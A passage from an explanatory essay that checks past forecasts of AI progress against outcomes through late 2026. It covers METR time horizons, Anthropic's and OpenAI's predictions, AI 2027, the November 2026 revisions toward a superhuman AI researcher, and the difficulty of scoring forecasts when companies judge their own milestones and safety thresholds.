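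METR published a figure of 27 hours in November, close to her original median of 24. On the old, easier tasks the figure could well be over 100, but nobody can now measure it, so the January forecast will look good and the correction bad when scored against published numbers. Forecasters who publicly admit an error tend to get credit for honesty, and people easily forget that the correction is also a forecast.

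Greenblatt's record is similar. He had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but in the spring he revised that to "a decent amount faster". Zvi Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. These forecasters follow the evidence closely, but they mostly extrapolated trends that then got steeper.

### Deployment forecasts that came too early

Companies' forecasts about their own work have more often been too early. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to write 90% of code between June and September of that year, and said it might write essentially all of it by about March 2026. Around May 2026, Anthropic, whose staff had better access to Claude than anyone else, reported that the model wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged.

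Amodei's measure, the share of code written by AI, was also a poor one. Even if AI had reached 90% on time, engineers would have learned very little about how much of their work it could take over. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's committed code in the autumn of 2025, while staff said it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

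The larger Anthropic forecast is harder to judge. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post in late 2025, gave that a 6% chance. He also compressed the *AI 2027* scenario to fit that forecast and listed what should happen along the way if Anthropic was right. By September 2026, AI would be making research engineers about five times as fast, and agents would usually complete engineering tasks that take people many months.

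Anthropic seems to have reached the uplift checkpoint, but the other checkpoint is still far off. Anthropic's staff said in October that AI made them 12 times as productive. In the same month, OpenAI's agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Anthropic would look ahead of schedule against a forecast that included only the uplift checkpoint.

*AI 2027* has also had mixed results. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised that figure to 75% in July. Second Thoughts reports that they estimated AI's uplift to research at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point, and argues that benchmark scores and data center construction had raised the average. One of the scenario's authors replied there that company revenue had since overtaken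 the forecast.

In August the AI Futures Project put the pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's and listed some clear errors. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and public concern about AI had grown much less than the scenario assumed. The scenario was about right on how far Chinese models lag, at six months against a measured seven. Naam's comparison is the harshest. In the scenario, agents can already complete tasks several months long, and he calculates that this is more than a hundred times the length of the real research tasks they can complete at an 80% success rate.

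### Too low on tests, too high on work?

The record fits the idea that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate what AI does at work, up to a point. The neatest example comes from one person in one post. Greenblatt wrote in late 2025 that the METR trend implied a 16-hour time horizon at the end of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached that in the spring. He also expected that by early 2027 agents would succeed more often than not at a full day's engineering task inside an AI company. OpenAI's October figures imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours on real work, and at the recent pace it would be between four and five hours in March. His benchmark forecast was too low and his workplace forecast looks too high. (He had in mind engineers without much context, who take longer, so the second error may be smaller than it seems.)

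The programmers in METR's 2025 trial also fit this pattern, because they expected AI to save them time and it slowed them down. The panel's revenue forecast doesn't fit. Revenue measures what customers pay to use AI in the real world, and the forecast was about half the true figure. By METR's estimate, Greenblatt's forecast of the speed-up in AI progress was also too low.

The cases fit somewhat better when divided by whether the forecast was about AI working alone or with human help. Forecasts that AI would work unaided came too early, while forecasts of how much people would pay for AI, and gain from it with human help, were often too low. In OpenAI's data, more than half of the successful longer tasks needed a person to step in, yet customers will pay for an agent like that. *AI 2027* is an exception because it overestimated early uplift, and there are too few cases to be confident in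 this pattern.

The pattern also comes partly from who makes the forecasts. Researchers with a reputation for accuracy tend to forecast benchmark scores, where they can extrapolate from a trend and others can see their mistakes. Deployment forecasts come disproportionately from executives, who are raising money and setting goals for staff. Sam Altman's 2022 forecast about prompt engineering was one of the few deployment forecasts to come out roughly right, and his company had no reason to preserve that skill.

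### The revisions of November 2026

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before moved several forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, whereas Lifland's median had been about 2030. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than keep a team of the best ones with no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to automate all white-collar work.

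Their starting point is METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, from which they calculate that AI was multiplying Anthropic's pace by about 1.7. They then tried several routes to a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's choice of experiments | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much work Claude leads | Late 2027 |
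| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

Several of these five methods rely on data from a single company, much of it from staff polls, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each used independent data.

The last row needs particular care because in August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that the speed-up would reach 1.7 by November. Keeping only the matching runs therefore means discarding more than 96 of every 100. That is the right procedure if the model is sound and something unlikely has happened. If the model is wrong, the remaining runs have the right speed-up for the wrong reasons, and their dates mean little. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model but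 reached no strong conclusion.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people revised their forecasts too far. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of faster progress, but not faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. A model of Greenblatt's implies that if experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast even if AI helped no more than before. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips.

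He also doubts the self-reports. AI's help could explain most of the speed-up only if it made researchers work about seven times as fast. In the model he uses, that is worth about as much as having 50 times as many researchers, so Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI's staff, asked a similar question, said they would give up 40% of headcount, which by the same arithmetic means they work only about 1.3 times as fast.

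This is the best argument against the 2027 dates, but it compares figures with different baselines. According to Tadepalli, OpenAI's question asked for a comparison with GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. His 1.3 therefore measures the gain over a model that was already useful, while Anthropic's staff compared themselves with having no AI. The uplift over no AI must be higher, and he agrees that it probably is, though not by much.

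Tadepalli's other point matters more for engineers outside the AI companies. A superhuman AI researcher would be superhuman at research that can be scored and tested by experiment. Extending that ability to all white-collar work, including deciding where a firm's complaints about missing parcels should go, may require data from other fields that nobody has collected. METR's report has no evidence on that step.

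In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks the news should have changed people's views less, because the companies had been saying much the same for months.

### What counts as having happened

Most of these forecasts would be hard to score even with perfect information. For example, Anthropic said it "expects" powerful AI, which could mean a probability of 50% or more, while other statements by the company and Amodei sounded closer to 25%. Greenblatt set his own criteria, under which the forecast fails if AI clearly can't fully automate AI research, most remote scientific work or most remote office work by the start of July 2027.

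Even then, one result would settle less than people will claim. If Anthropic meant a 50% chance of powerful AI by the forecast date and Greenblatt meant 6%, its failure to arrive by then would favor Greenblatt's forecast by a factor of about 1.9 (94% to 50%), while its arrival would favor Anthropic's by a factor of more than eight. A single missed date should lower trust in a bold forecaster only a little, but a run of them should lower it much more.

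The AI Futures Project's milestones are more exact, but no company will test them directly, because that would mean firing every engineer to see whether AI alone does better. The closest available test is to ask staff, as OpenAI did, what share of their colleagues they would trade for their agents, and to watch whether the answer rises from 40% toward 100%.

Definitions also change while a forecast is running. The group has used a superhuman coder as its milestone, then the somewhat weaker Automated Coder, and now leads with the superhuman AI researcher, so its medians can't be plotted as one series without conversion. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it rates, which left one of AI Digest's questions with no answer. Epoch AI removes tasks from its test once models can do them, which has the same effect on a forecast that AI will "do the job", because the job comes to mean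 the remaining tasks.

Forecasters can also add conditions to a forecast after publishing it. In August, the AI Futures Project announced that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The condition is reasonable, and the group's authors had previously disagreed, without noticing, about whether to assume it. But Amodei has called for a voluntary slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, The Indian Express reports. If the companies slow down, nobody will be able to tell whether the 2027 dates were right.

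### Companies as their own judges

In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern but did not define a threshold for success. It announced in September 2026 that it had met the goal. In figures it published a month later, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. That would be quite normal for a human intern, so the claim is defensible. But it would have been about as defensible at 30% or 60%, so it is a weak test of the forecast. The goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 has the same problem unless OpenAI says in advance what the system must do.

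Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, thought the company had already crossed it.

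The public version of the August risk report says AI was not yet speeding up research by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two was plausible. Because the estimate is so close to two, and METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3, whoever writes the report can decide whether to place the company above or below two. The company's incentives also depend on the goal, since meeting a research goal impresses investors while meeting a safety threshold brings obligations.

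Outside checks depend on the companies' permission. Anthropic is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that company policy decides who gets such access, which makes these reviewers far less independent than bank examiners. METR says that researchers on both sides are still quite uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence Anthropic withheld.

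Unreleased models make it hard to tell whether and when a forecast has come true. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that, according to The Indian Express, are behind the speed-up. Outsiders can't test them. A forecast about "the best AI" can therefore come true months before anyone outside the company can confirm it, or fail despite rumors that it came true. Forecasters could avoid some of this by naming public models in their claims, as METR does with its 27-hour figure. Few do, because the models that matter for AI research are internal.

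### Progress that feeds on itself

A forecast of when AI will automate AI research has to allow for AI speeding up the research on the way. Suppose that at the pace of 2024, AI would need three more years of progress to replace human researchers. (Nobody knows the real figure.) The wait then depends on the current speed-up and on whether it keeps growing:

| Pace compared with the old one | Wait |
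|---|---|
| Unchanged | 36 months |
| 1.3 times, constant | 28 months |
| 2 times, constant | 18 months |
| 3 times, constant | 12 months |
| 2 times now, doubling every year | 12 months |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 alone gives waits from one year to more than two. Compounding from the middle of that range shortens the wait as much as starting at the top, which is why Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, though she doesn't treat that as a firm prediction.

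Past data can't show whether the speed-up will compound, because until recently AI contributed too little to research for the effect to appear. METR saw no sign that chips, data or ideas would become a bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Tadepalli points to Google DeepMind, whose public models have caught up with its rivals' even though its reported automation looks more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI's help with research were already decisive, the company getting the most help should be pulling ahead.
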